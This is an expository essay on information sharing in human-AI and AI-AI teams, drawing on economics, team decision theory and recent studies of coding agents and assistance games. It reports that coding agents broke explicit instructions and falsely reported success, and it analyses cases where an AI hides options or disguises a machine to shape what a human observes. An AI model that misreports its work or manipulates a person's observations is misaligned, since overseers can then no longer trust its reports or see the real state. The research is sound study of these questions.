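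A code that suits one department may not suit another. If a second department most often sees a condition that is rare in the first, a common code with two labels takes an average of 1.6 across both departments, compared with 1.4 if each has its own. The common code is worthwhile only if the cooperation it allows is worth more than the extra 0.2 per case. In Crémer and colleagues' model, the departments should share the whole code or use entirely different words, perhaps with a manager who translates between them, rather than sharing only part of it.

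An AI could probably do the translating, since it can learn far more words than a specialist has time to learn. The limit on vocabulary would then apply mainly to the human. But the AI still has to know the code, and the GPT-5 models in Jones and colleagues' experiment rarely picked up the short names that people proposed. Until models get better at this, writing the code down in advance is safer.

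### Knowledge that is hard to pass on

Some knowledge doesn't fit into any code. The economist Friedrich Hayek made this point in 1945 against central planning, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) recount in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. Much of what people know concerns a particular time and place and is out of date by the time it reaches anyone else. People also know things they can't put into words. Herbert Simon's work on the limits of human reasoning implies that even if people could send everything they know, nobody at the centre could process it all.

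Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens all these obstacles. It makes written records searchable, can learn unspoken skills from recordings of experts at work, finds patterns that no human could list, and can process far more information than a human manager. For example, a shopkeeper may once have known better than any executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but a retailer can now work this out from its sales data. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig conclude that control will tend to move towards the centre, especially where decisions depend strongly on one another.

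The argument is convincing for knowledge that gets recorded. Every sale is recorded, but a doctor's impression that a patient looks worse than yesterday usually isn't, and an AI can't learn from data that doesn't exist. Hospitals could record much more than they do now, so this limit may ease. Patterns that no human could list are also hard for the AI to explain to the doctor. It can still give her a probability, but as the radiology experiment showed, she may not be able to tell how much of the evidence behind it she already has.

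### How well AI agents share what they know

Language models can put most of what they know into words, so teams of them might communicate easily. Park and colleagues tested this in TeamGym, a collection of team problems. For each problem, they identified a set of decisive facts that settled the answer only when all of them were combined. They gave all the facts to one model, gave some to each of several models, or gave the models documents in which they had to find their share.

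Splitting the facts lowered the success rate by 22.9 percentage points, and having to find them in documents lowered it by another 19.9 points. A doctor usually has to find the relevant facts herself, since nobody gives her a list of the observations that matter. To know which observations to pass on, she needs some idea of what the AI is missing.

Very short messages were part of the problem. In one test, GPT-5.5 worked on contracts and civil rights lawsuits with a limit on the length of each message. Raising the limit from 32 to 128 tokens (roughly 25 to 100 English words) increased the success rate from 55.3% to 78.6%. Doubling it to 256 tokens brought no further gain. Groves and Radner's managers needed only one number, but they knew in advance which number the decision required, while these models had to discover what was needed during the conversation.

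Teams also lost information when members were asked narrow questions. In some teams, a coordinator chose who spoke next and asked that member a specific question. On financial problems, these teams did worse than teams whose members took turns, by 17.8 points when the decisive facts were evenly spread and by 31.4 when they were concentrated in one member. Someone who holds several decisive facts will often mention only the one the question is about. When the researchers replaced the coordinator's questions with "It is your turn to contribute", the coordinated teams' disadvantage was no longer significantly larger when the facts were concentrated. A doctor may likewise learn more from an AI by asking what she should know about a patient than by asking about one test result.

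But more messages can make the team's decision worse. On a set of tax problems, some members had documents to read but none of the decisive facts. With everyone's messages, the final decision maker succeeded 21.2% of the time. When the researchers deleted those members' messages and changed nothing else, success rose to 68.9%. The messages may have hurt because they were misleading or just because they were long, and it's unclear from the experiment which. Either way, a decision maker who used information perfectly would have done no worse with them.

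Training can teach models to communicate better. Park and colleagues trained a small model by rewarding it only for the quality of the team's final decision. The share of conversations in which every member spoke rose from 61.7% to 86.7% on the problems they used to check its progress. The model trained on financial problems with two or three members, and its score on new problems of the same type with four members rose from 33.5% to 41.1%. This was a single training run, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

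All of these teams were made up of AIs, and models newer than GPT-5.5 may lose less when the facts are split. The results show that a model can be good at solving problems on its own without being good at sharing information. They can't show how much a doctor and an AI would lose, because people forget things, get tired of reading and notice things that aren't in any document.

### People who hold different facts

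Psychologists have studied the same difficulty in people since the 1980s, using *hidden profile* tasks. In these tasks, each person's facts favour one option, but all the facts together favour another. Groups often choose the wrong one. They spend more time discussing facts everyone already has, and members tend to mention facts that support the option they first preferred.

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI could help groups make a decision. In the study, 281 groups of five people each chose one of three fictional cities for a sporting event. Each advantage counted as 1 and each drawback as −1. With all the facts, the best city scored 6 and the next best scored 2, but every member's own facts favoured the second-best city. Some groups had a facilitator, either a person or GPT-4o, whose job was to hear from everyone and keep track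 of the pros and cons. GPT-4o sent the group a message every 90 seconds.

Groups facilitated by GPT-4o shared more information, mainly because their least active members participated more. But neither kind of facilitator significantly affected which city the groups chose. Groups with GPT-4o still left out some facts, and a few missing facts can be enough to keep the wrong city looking best.

The AI in this experiment had no facts of its own, so it helped a team of people but was not a member of it. *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2025) describes a task closer to the doctor's situation, in which one person leads three followers, either all people or all language models, and the decisive facts are spread among them. The task is designed to measure the leader's skill, not what a mixed team loses when facts are divided among its members. Direct evidence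 on that loss is still scarce.

### How often coding agents ask

Programming provides much more data from real work. The user knows what the program is for, while the AI agent has usually read more of the code. The agent can ask when it is unsure, and the user can interrupt.

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions for *SWE-chat* from programmers who had agreed to publish them. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. Users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code it wrote. After about 46% of prompts, they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. These programmers were early adopters working on public projects, and the data exclude sessions whose results the user abandoned completely.

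Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports more favourable results from 500,000 sessions with the same agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to Cosmic, a software vendor, Claude Code asked questions in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and users interrupted it in 7.1%. The two studies cover different users and may count questions differently, so it is unclear which is closer to typical use. In both, however, the agent asks far less often than the users in Baumann and colleagues' data object to its work.

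People also change how they communicate with an agent as they gain experience. In Anthropic's data, new users let the agent work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving everything to speaking up only about exceptions. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, some of which the agent could have asked for earlier.

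Asking more questions would prevent only some of the failures. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyzed 16,118 breakdowns that led users to object, some of them from sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected. The agent had misread what the user wanted in 27% of the breakdowns, and 44% of those misreadings began when the agent filled a gap in the request with a plausible guess. For example, one user asked for pagination, meaning separate pages, and got a page that scrolled forever. These guesses therefore account for about 12% of all the breakdowns. However, a language model assigned the causes, and it agreed with human experts only 72% of the time.

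In 38% of the breakdowns, the agent received an explicit instruction and broke it. In 23% (the categories overlap), the agent gave a false account of its own work, such as reporting success when something was still broken. A false report is worse than a missing one because the user has no reason to ask again.

An agent should ask a question when guessing would waste more time on average than asking would take, so a low rate of questions isn't a fault in itself. Suppose a wrong guess would waste 30 minutes and a question would take 2 minutes of the user's time. If the agent is 80% sure what a request means, guessing wastes 6 minutes on average, so it should ask. If it is 98% sure, guessing wastes only 0.6 minutes on average, so it should go ahead. According to *CONTRA* (2026), agents that decide for themselves whether to ask often miss necessary questions. Another method has a model write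 several programs for the same request and asks about differences in how they behave, but many of its questions are unnecessary. *CONTRA* adds a check that each question is relevant to the request and that the user hasn't already answered it. With a limit of five questions, it identified the necessary ones more accurately than the earlier methods for all four coding agents tested.

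## Reaching a joint estimate by exchanging predictions

A doctor and an AI can each estimate a probability even when they can't explain what they know. If the AI gives 70%, the doctor replies with 40%, and they keep revising, they might combine what they know without sharing the facts behind their estimates. Whether this works depends on what each can infer from the other's estimates.

### Aumann's theorem

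In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that if two people start from the same probabilities, update by Bayes' rule, and have *common knowledge* of their estimates of an event's probability, those estimates must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. The result holds even if neither person knows what evidence the other has.

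Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives a short proof. If it is common knowledge that the doctor's estimate is q₁, she would make that estimate after anything she could observe in the states that common knowledge leaves open. The probability of the event across all these states is an average of her possible estimates, so it is q₁. If the AI's estimate of q₂ is also common knowledge, the same argument shows that this probability is q₂, so the two estimates are equal.

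A human and an AI may need to exchange estimates more than once before their estimates become common knowledge. In an example adapted from Liang, a patient has one of nine equally likely conditions, and only conditions 3 and 4 need treatment. The doctor learns from her examination whether the condition is in the group 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. The AI learns from its test whether the condition is in the group 1–4, 5–8 or 9. The patient has condition 1, so the doctor puts the chance that the patient needs treatment at 1/3, and the AI puts it at 1/2.

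They announce these estimates at the same time, and neither learns anything. The AI already knew that the doctor had seen 1–3 or 4–6, and she would say 1/3 in either case. She already knew that the AI had seen 1–4. So both repeat their estimates, and this time the AI learns something. If the doctor had seen 4–6, she would have learned from the AI's 1/2 that the condition was 4 and changed her estimate to 1. Because she didn't, the AI concludes that she saw 1–3 and changes its own estimate to 1/3. They now agree on the estimate they would have reached by pooling their information.

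Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that such an exchange always ends in agreement if the number of states is finite. But the AI could interpret the doctor's repeated answer only because it knew what she might have observed and could rely on her to reason perfectly and report honestly. The doctor and the AI also need to start from the same probabilities, called a shared prior. Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* lists many reasons why real people keep disagreeing despite the theorem, such as ignoring evidence they dislike or arguing for sport. He observes that several of these no longer apply once people share a prior, because they then agree on how to weigh any piece of evidence. A doctor and an AI probably don't share one, since she learned from her own patients and the AI learned from other people's records.

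### How long agreement takes

Aaronson proved that two members with a common prior can very probably bring their estimates within ε of each other by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits, however much each of them knows. He had initially suspected that the conversation would have to be absurdly long, which might explain why honest, rational people disagree. If the members accept a probability δ of failing, they need on the order of 1/(δε²) messages. Each message can be as short as two bits, which is enough to show whether the sender's estimate is well above, well below or close to what an outsider would infer from the conversation alone.

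The bound doesn't depend on how much the members know, because every disagreement makes them more accurate and their accuracy can only improve so much. Let y be 1 if a patient is ill and 0 if not. Suppose one member states a probability p and the other replies q. The second member has taken p into account, so among all patients for whom the members state p and then q, a share q are ill. In that group, the average of (y − p)² exceeds the average of (y − q)² by exactly (q − p)².

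Each reply therefore lowers the average squared error by the average squared gap between the two statements. The error of the first estimate is at most 0.25. If the gap is at least ε for a share δ of patients, the reply lowers the error by at least δε², so there can be at most 1/(4δε²) such replies. When ε and δ are both 0.1, the limit is 250 replies, regardless of how many patient records the AI has read.

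No hospital could manage 250 replies per patient, but 250 is the worst case. The calculations are a bigger obstacle. Aaronson also found a way for members with limited computing power to imitate perfect reasoners. The time this takes doesn't depend on how much they know, but it grows exponentially with 1/ε⁶, so he does not consider it practical.

### Agreeing without learning anything

Aaronson's bound is about agreement, and members can agree on a poor estimate. Suppose the doctor and the AI each flip a fair coin in private and want to know whether the two coins match. Whatever their own coin shows, each thinks the chance of a match is one half. They agree at once, and repeating their predictions would never reveal the answer, even though together they know it. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, call this a false consensus.

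Something similar could happen in a hospital. Suppose everyone has blood type A or B with equal probability, and only the doctor knows the patient's type and only the AI knows the donor's. Each would give a 50% chance that the types match. If either reported the blood type they knew, the other could immediately tell whether the types match.

Exchanging estimates works perfectly in the operating-theatre example. The patient needs an operation only if both signs are present, so a doctor who finds a tender abdomen says 50%, and one who doesn't says 0%. Unlike the estimates in the coin example, hers reveals exactly what she observed.

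Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, found a condition that rules out false consensus. The members' signals must be *substitutes*, meaning that each signal reduces the squared error less for someone who already knows the other. If this remains true after any partial disclosure during the conversation, two members who nearly agree are also close to the estimate they would reach by pooling their signals. The coins violate the condition badly, because the second coin lowers the squared error by 0.25 for someone who knows the first and by nothing for someone who doesn't. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the operating-theatre example, the exchange succeeds even though the signs are not substitutes. A sign lowers the squared error by 0.0625 on its own and by 0.125 when added to the other.

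Kong and Schoenebeck proved a similar result for signals that are independent *given the outcome*, as when two diagnosticians make unrelated mistakes. They measure the value of a signal by how much it reduces uncertainty about the outcome. With such signals, each member has to state an estimate only once, because the other can combine the two by multiplying odds:

joint odds = doctor's odds × AI's odds / prior odds

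The rare-disease example from an earlier section has this structure. The odds that a random patient has the disease are 1 to 999, and a flag from either member alone raises them to 70 to 999. If both flag the patient, the formula gives odds of 70 × 70 to 999, or about 4.9 to 1, which matches the earlier result.

The members have to exchange probabilities for this to work. If they only told each other what they would do, both would say "don't treat" about every patient, and they would miss the sick patients whom both had flagged. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) shows that a longer conversation doesn't necessarily help either. In its example, two perfect reasoners take turns revealing evidence about a yes-or-no question that depends on three facts. If they exchange probabilities, they combine all three. If they exchange only their preferred answers,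 they keep repeating the answer that the first fact suggested, which is wrong in a quarter of cases.

### Calibration in place of perfect reasoning

The derivation of the 250 replies used only one property of a perfect reasoner: among the patients for whom the statements are p and q, a fraction q are ill. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) calls this property *conversation calibration* and shows that it can replace both Bayes' rule and the common prior.

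In their protocol, a new patient arrives each day. The AI states a prediction, the doctor replies with hers, and they take turns until their predictions are within ε of each other. Both then learn the outcome. If both are calibrated in this sense, then over enough days they agree within 1/(ε²δ) rounds on at least a fraction 1 − δ of days. On those days, their final predictions have a lower squared error than either member's initial predictions, and the guaranteed improvement grows with the length of the conversation.

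The AI can meet this condition easily, because Collina and colleagues give an efficient method for making any prediction model approximately calibrated in conversation with any partner. The doctor has to calibrate her own predictions. When the AI predicts 70% and she replies with 40%, 40% of those patients must turn out to be ill. Her prediction must match the share of ill patients for every other pair of predictions too, and in every round. If both round to the nearest 10 points, there are 121 possible pairs. To check one round with 20 patients per pair, a hospital would need at least 2,420 patients whose outcomes it knows.

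She could avoid giving numbers by naming the treatment she thinks best. The AI would do the same, and they would stop when each considered the other's choice nearly as good as its own. Collina and colleagues prove that this takes at most 1/(εδ) rounds. But her private probabilities must still be right on average for each pair of treatments the two might name. She and the AI may also agree on a treatment without using all their information, as the rare-disease example shows.

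If the doctor isn't calibrated, her reply can make the estimate worse. Suppose 65% of the patients for whom the AI says 70% and she says 40% are really ill. Replacing the AI's 70% with her 40% raises the average squared error in that group by 0.06. However, an AI that has seen enough of these cases can learn that this pair of predictions corresponds to a 65% chance of illness, and answer 65%. Shi and colleagues prove that such a correction can fully undo some common distortions, including exaggerated confidence and a tendency to drift towards the other member's last answer. If the AI answers last, the doctor's errors therefore only need to be consistent, which is much more realistic than expecting her to be calibrated, though the AI would have to relearn the correction if her habits changed.

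Calibration guarantees that the members improve on their initial predictions, but the two coin-flippers are perfectly calibrated and still learn nothing. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) therefore also requires members to make full use of their own observations. For each pair of statements, no linear formula based on what a member can see would have predicted better than that member's replies. In the long run, the pair's predictions are then at least as accurate as the best linear formula based on their combined observations, although neither has seen the other's data.

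An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. The right dose of a drug differs from the usual dose by s + t. The doctor has measured s with an instrument that is off by n, so her reading is s + n. The AI knows t from the patient's genes and n from the instrument's service record. The three quantities are independent and follow bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1.

The doctor's best estimate is half her reading, and the AI's is t. The AI's estimate doesn't depend on n because the instrument's error is useless without the reading. Adding the two estimates gives an average squared error of 0.5, compared with 1.5 for the doctor alone and 1 for the AI alone, and no other way of combining them does better. But if the AI is told the doctor's estimate, it can double it to recover the reading, subtract n, and state exactly the right dose. Its reply can therefore use n, which its first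 estimate left out. Collina and colleagues prove that such replies are sometimes necessary even when all the best formulas are linear.

The guarantee extends to other kinds of formula on one condition. Whenever a formula using both members' information predicts better than a constant guess, some formula using only one member's information must also do so. Matching coins do not meet this condition. The best linear formula for two coins is to say one half every time, so the guarantee for linear formulas does not ensure anything better than a constant guess there.

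### The no-free-lunch theorem

Many hospitals would prefer something simpler than a conversation, such as averaging the two probabilities or following whichever member is more confident. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that almost any fixed formula for turning the two probabilities into a yes-or-no answer will, for some population, get fewer answers right than the *less* accurate member. The only formulas that avoid this are ones that essentially always follow the same member. The proof assumes that each member is calibrated on their own, so that when one says 80%, the answer is yes 80% of the time.

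The following ward, with invented numbers, illustrates the proof.

| Patients | Ill? | AI's estimate | Doctor's estimate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| 12 | Yes | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| 2 | Yes | 100% | 40% | 70% |

Averaging the predictions of two calibrated members can be less accurate than relying on either one alone. Suppose a ward has 17 patients, 14 of whom are ill. The AI gives 15 patients an 80% chance of being ill, and 12 of them are. The doctor gives five patients a 40% chance, and two of them are. Each member is certain, correctly, that the remaining patients are ill. If patients are classed as ill when their probability is above 50%, the AI is right about 14 patients and the doctor about 15. Averaging classes everyone as ill, so it is right about 14. In a second ward of 17 patients, the AI and the doctor swap roles. Across both wards, each member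 is right about 29 of the 34 patients, but averaging is right about only 28. Following the more confident member gives the same result as averaging.

A hospital that responds by treating "80% and 40%" as a no could be wrong in another ward. Suppose four ill patients there receive those two estimates. The AI can't tell them apart from one healthy patient, and the doctor can't tell them apart from six other healthy patients. The AI's estimate is then 80% for a group in which four of five are ill, and the doctor's is 40% for a group in which four of ten are ill. Both are still calibrated, but now everyone with that pair of estimates is ill. Knowing that both are calibrated therefore lets us interpret each estimate on its own, but gives us almost no information about how likely a patient with both estimates is to be ill.

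The one exception is when a calibrated member is completely certain, because nothing the other member knows can change the answer. One member can then make all the decisions while the other overrules only obvious errors, which Peng and colleagues suggest as a possible model of collaboration. This requires a member whose certainty is reliable, and the people in the fact-checking experiment were often wrong when they called a statement certainly false.

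The theorem also depends on scoring each answer as right or wrong. If the aim is instead a probability with a small squared error, averaging the members' estimates never does worse than the less accurate member, but it can do worse than the more accurate one.

The positive results above are consistent with the theorem because they make extra assumptions. The odds formula assumes that the members' mistakes are unrelated once the outcome is known. In Collina and colleagues' setting, the members can reply to each other, and each reply is calibrated given what the other has just said. In the first ward, a doctor who was about to say 40% would hear either 80% or 100% from the AI. If she had learned what those numbers meant for such patients, she would answer "healthy" to the first and "ill" to the second, and be right every time. In the other ward, 80% from the AI would mean that such a patient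 was ill. She can know which ward she is in only from past outcomes or a correct prior. Exchanging predictions thus lets the members avoid sharing their raw data, but someone still has to learn how their predictions are related.

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives the conditions that the correlation between people's and models' errors must meet for the two to do better together than either does alone. In its tests on real forecasting questions, current models didn't naturally meet these conditions, and prompts designed to make the models' errors differ from people's had little effect.

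### Exchanges between AI agents

Shi and colleagues tested whether exchanging probabilities helps language models work together. Two copies of a model each saw half the squares of a small maze and took turns advising on the next move. For three of the four models, stating probabilities worked no better than naming a move, and for the fourth it helped slightly. When the researchers used past results to correct the stated probabilities, the share of mazes solved after four rounds at least doubled for every model.

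Part of this improvement was trivial, because the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule that removed votes for up or left helped about as much as the full correction. For GPT-5, the full correction did slightly better, so the probabilities seem to have provided some additional information. Even then, the models did much worse than small networks trained on the mazes.

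Passing on whole responses, including the reasoning, didn't help. Two of the models did this and solved almost no mazes, although GPT-5.4-nano could solve over 85% of the mazes when it saw them whole. Stronger models are now available, and they may state or interpret probabilities better.

### Tests with people

*Public and Private Information* (McKelvey and Page, 1990) reports an experiment on such exchanges between people. Participants with private information acted, saw a public summary of what everyone had done, and could then revise their actions. Their behavior roughly matched the theory of perfect reasoners, but they used the information less efficiently than the theory predicted and pooled only part of it.

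People also find it hard to state probabilities that match how often they are right, as Nalisnick and colleagues note. Practice may help. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), participants judged the probability that a cell in a picture was a "blast", an immature blood cell. They learned the right answer for each of the first 100 pictures, and in the next phase they saw only an AI's prediction. Such practice trains ordinary calibration, but Collina and colleagues' protocol requires people to be calibrated for every statement the AI might make, which is much harder.

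How people respond to an AI's confidence can also limit what they gain from it. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), participants guessed whether a card was red or black, saw how confident an AI was, and guessed again. The experiment varied how well the AI's confidence aligned with the participants' own. Participants were more likely to choose red when either they or the AI had more confidence in red. When alignment was poor, even the best strategy that followed this pattern was less accurate, though the two confidence levels together contained about as much information as when alignment was good. A developer who can't change how people respond could therefore adjust the AI's stated confidence to align better with theirs.

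An AI's reply can also lead people to give up a correct answer. In a test in *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026), people saw an image for one second and counted the shapes in it. They then saw a set of possible counts from an AI, looked at the image again for half a second and revised their answer. When the AI's set left out a correct count that someone had already given, the omission could lead that person to abandon it. The paper's method limits how often the AI leaves out such a count, and how often it fails to offer the correct count to someone who has missed it.

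These experiments gave people one or a few chances to revise their estimates, whereas Aumann's theorem is about what happens when revision continues until nobody wants to change. In Aaronson's example of two perfect reasoners, Bob thinks an event has a 5% chance and Alice, having heard this, says 90%. She should then expect his next estimate to be 90% on average. The radiologists in the earlier experiment, by contrast, moved only a small part of the way towards the AI's estimates.

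In Kovach and colleagues' experiment with photographs of faces, participants moved their estimates an average of 7 points towards the AI's verdict. Those who already put the chance that someone was over 21 at about 62% or more typically didn't change their estimate when the AI agreed with them. In the example with nine conditions, the AI learned what the doctor had seen from her repeated estimate, because she would have changed it if she had seen different evidence. But if she repeats her estimate whenever the AI seems to confirm it, the AI can learn much less from her answer.

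## Actions that reveal or hide information

A doctor can also learn from what an AI does. If the AI changes a patient's medication overnight, the morning's test results depend partly on the information the AI had, so the change affects both the patient and what the doctor learns. Gupta and colleagues call a team *dynamic* if one member's action affects another's information. Radner's theorem doesn't cover such teams, and the best rules for them can be very strange.

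### Witsenhausen's counterexample

Some control theorists conjectured that linear rules would be best even in dynamic teams if actions had linear effects, the payoff was quadratic and all uncertainty followed bell curves. Witsenhausen (1968), in *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control*, disproved this using a problem with only two decisions.

In a medical version of his problem, x₀ is the distance of a patient's blood sugar from its target, in arbitrary units. It follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The AI knows x₀ exactly and can change the level by u₁, but large changes have side effects, which add k²u₁² to the team's loss. The new level is x₁ = x₀ + u₁. The doctor then takes a reading y = x₁ + v, where the error v follows a bell curve with variance 1, and lowers the level by u₂. Her change has no side effects. The team wants to minimize the average of

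k²u₁² + (x₁ − u₂)²

The AI has perfect information but should act sparingly. The doctor can act freely but has only a noisy reading, and the two can't talk to each other.

In the standard example, σ = 5 and k = 0.2. A linear rule for the AI leaves a fixed share of x₀ and removes the rest.

| What the AI does | Side effects | Remaining error | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
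| Removes all of x₀ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Leaves 96% of x₀ | 0.002 | 0.958 | 0.960 |
| Leaves 4% of x₀ | 0.918 | 0.042 | 0.960 |
| Moves every patient to 5 or −5 | 0.404 | 0.000 | 0.404 |
| Moves every patient to 4 or −4 | 0.363 | 0.002 | 0.365 |

The third and fourth rows are the two best linear rules, which are equally good. Witsenhausen's rule, in the fifth row, loses less than half as much. The AI moves patients with a positive x₀ to 5 and the others to −5. This takes a patient who was only 0.5 above the target much further from it. But the doctor only has to tell 5 from −5, and her reading is almost never wrong by enough to confuse the two, so she corrects the level almost perfectly.

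No linear rule can do this, because it only stretches or shrinks the bell curve. If the AI leaves levels with a variance of P, the doctor's average squared error is P/(1 + P), which stays close to 1 unless P is small. Making P small requires large changes. A nonlinear rule can instead gather the patients into groups far enough apart for her to recognize.

Witsenhausen noted that more than two levels would do better still. Lu and Li (2026) used a computer search to find a rule with a loss of 0.174 (*The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*).

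### Why the pair can get stuck

Radner's proof relied on concavity, which fails here because the AI's rule changes what the doctor can learn from her reading. The rule halfway between the two best linear rules leaves 50% of x₀ and has a loss of 1.11, higher than either of theirs.

The best linear pairs are also member-by-member optimal. If the doctor multiplies her reading by a fixed number, the AI faces an ordinary quadratic problem, and its best response is linear. If the AI's rule is linear, so is the doctor's best response. A doctor and an AI who started with linear rules and adjusted in turn would therefore never find the nonlinear rules that reduce their loss from 0.96 to 0.174.

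Lu and Li proved exactly when linear rules are best. If σ is 1/2 or less, they are best for every k. If σ is 5, they are best only when k is at least 1.98, and side effects then matter so much that the AI should remove less than a thousandth of x₀. When linear rules are not best, the optimal rule is too irregular to write with finitely many polynomial pieces, or with any of a much broader class of functions. The proof concerns only exact solutions, so simple rules may still come close to the optimal one.

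Whether linear rules are best depends on the payoff as well as the information. Lu and Li report that Bansal and Başar proved linear rules are best in a similar team if the payoff contains no product of the two members' decisions. The payoff would contain no such product if the doctor had to estimate the original level x₀ instead of correcting the new one.

The problem is harder when more members act in turn. In *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*, Zhu and Başar (2026) studied chains in which each member sees only a noisy reading of what the previous one left behind. Members in the middle have to interpret the previous member's action and make their own action informative for the next. Even when only the last member could use a nonlinear rule, one three-member example had three local optima, and the best one changed abruptly at two levels of initial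 uncertainty.

### When the simple theory still works

If the doctor also knew x₀, the AI could do nothing, she could lower the level by x₀, and the loss would be zero. In *Team Decision Theory and Information Structures in Optimal Control Problems*, Ho and Chu (1972) found the general condition, which they call *partially nested* information. If one member's action affects what another observes, the member who acts later must know everything the earlier one knew.

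The condition works because members agree on their rules in advance. A doctor who knows x₀ and the AI's rule can calculate u₁ and subtract it from her reading. This leaves x₀ + v, which doesn't depend on the AI's rule, so the team is equivalent to a static one. If the payoff is quadratic and the signals are Gaussian, Radner's theorem applies and the best rules are linear. The reduction to a static team also works for other payoffs, but the best rules may not be linear.

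Members don't always have to share information at once, because it only has to travel as fast as the effects of their actions. Suppose the doctor and the AI manage two connected wards, and a decision in one ward takes a day to affect the other. Ho and Chu's result implies that linear rules will still be best if the two share their observations a day late. If a third ward affects the first only through the second, its observations can reach the first ward two days late.

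An AI that hands over a task should therefore pass on what it observed as well as the result. A programmer who receives only the changed code is like the doctor who has only a reading. Ho and Chu also point out that their reduction requires rules without randomness. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the handover should also include a record of the model's actions, which a user can't work out even with all the information the model had.

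Gupta and colleagues write that no systematic method works for all teams that lack nested information. Witsenhausen observed that problems without nested information arise whenever a decision maker has limited memory or controllers are far apart, so they are common. An AI agent that starts a new session without its earlier notes has limited memory, so it faces such a problem even when it works alone.

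### Assistance games with private observations

In Witsenhausen's problem, the AI makes the doctor's reading more informative. An AI can also sometimes help the team by making a person's observations less informative.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies when this happens. An *assistance game* is a model in which a human and an AI share a payoff that depends on something only the human knows, such as her preferences. The off-switch game is a simple example. In the paper's version, the human and the AI can each also have private observations of the world.

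An AI *interferes* with the human's observations if it chooses an action that leaves her with less information than another action that would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate payoff. "Less information" here means that someone with the fuller observation could reproduce the poorer one by discarding details or adding noise, without knowing anything else about the state.

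Often the AI has no reason to interfere. Suppose it tries to install a program on a computer where error messages are switched off, and the installation works half the time. Running an experiment earns 1 if the program works and −2 if it doesn't. Without messages, the human would lose 0.5 on average by running the experiment, so she doesn't. If the AI switches the messages on, she runs it only when the installation has worked, and the pair earns 0.5 on average. Emmons and colleagues prove that an AI with no private information never needs to interfere when both members' rules are optimal.

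### Interfering to convey what the AI knows

An AI may have to hide something to pass on its private information. In one of Emmons and colleagues' examples, a programmer asks her computer for a list of the available versions of CUDA, a package for computing on graphics chips. Only the AI knows which versions are compatible with her other software. It can't send her a message, but it can remove versions from the list. She earns 1 if she installs a compatible version and 0 otherwise.

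Suppose the list has three versions and only one is compatible. If the AI leaves the list alone, the human chooses correctly a third of the time. If it removes the two incompatible versions, she always chooses correctly, even if she doesn't know that the AI edited the list.

This is consistent with the first section's guarantee that better information never lowers a team's payoff. Hiding a version removes information when considered as a single action, but the AI's *rule* for what to hide adds information. A programmer who knows that the AI hides exactly the incompatible versions can tell that every version still listed will work. Emmons and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of rules always avoids interference when we count what the human learns from knowing the AI's rule.

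Hiding is still a crude way to communicate, because it can also remove facts that only the human could have used. Emmons and colleagues simulated a choice among five products. Each product's value is the sum of two qualities, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The human sees the first quality of every visible product. The AI sees the second quality of some or all of the products, and can hide products from her. If the AI sees the second quality of all five and the human always picks the visible product that looks best to her, the averages can be calculated exactly.

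| What the AI does | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Hides nothing | 1.333 |
| Hides the worst product by its own measure | 1.383 |
| Hides the worst two or the worst three | 1.417 |
| Hides all but one | 1.333 |
| Tells her everything it knows | 1.477 |

If the AI hides all but one product, it makes the choice itself, and the pair does no better than the AI would alone. In the simulations, the AI had more reason to hide products when it had more private information, and no reason to when it had none. Hiding all but one was best when the human chose almost at random.

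### Interfering to learn what the human wants

The AI may also interfere because it needs information from her. In another example, a researcher chooses between two computers for a job, and the AI will later choose one for her. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built around graphics chips (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and a little about the brand of processor. The AI knows neither preference. Both computers available today are CPU machines, but the AI can make one of them look like a GPU machine.

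She earns 1 today if she gets the brand she prefers, and 10 later if the AI chooses the type she prefers. Suppose all her possible preferences are equally likely. If the AI shows her the truth, she picks her preferred brand, but the AI learns nothing about the type and has to guess later, so the pair earns 1 + 5 = 6 on average. If the AI disguises one computer, her choice reveals which type she prefers. She gets her preferred brand only half the time, but the AI then chooses the right type, so the pair earns 0.5 + 10 = 10.5 on average.

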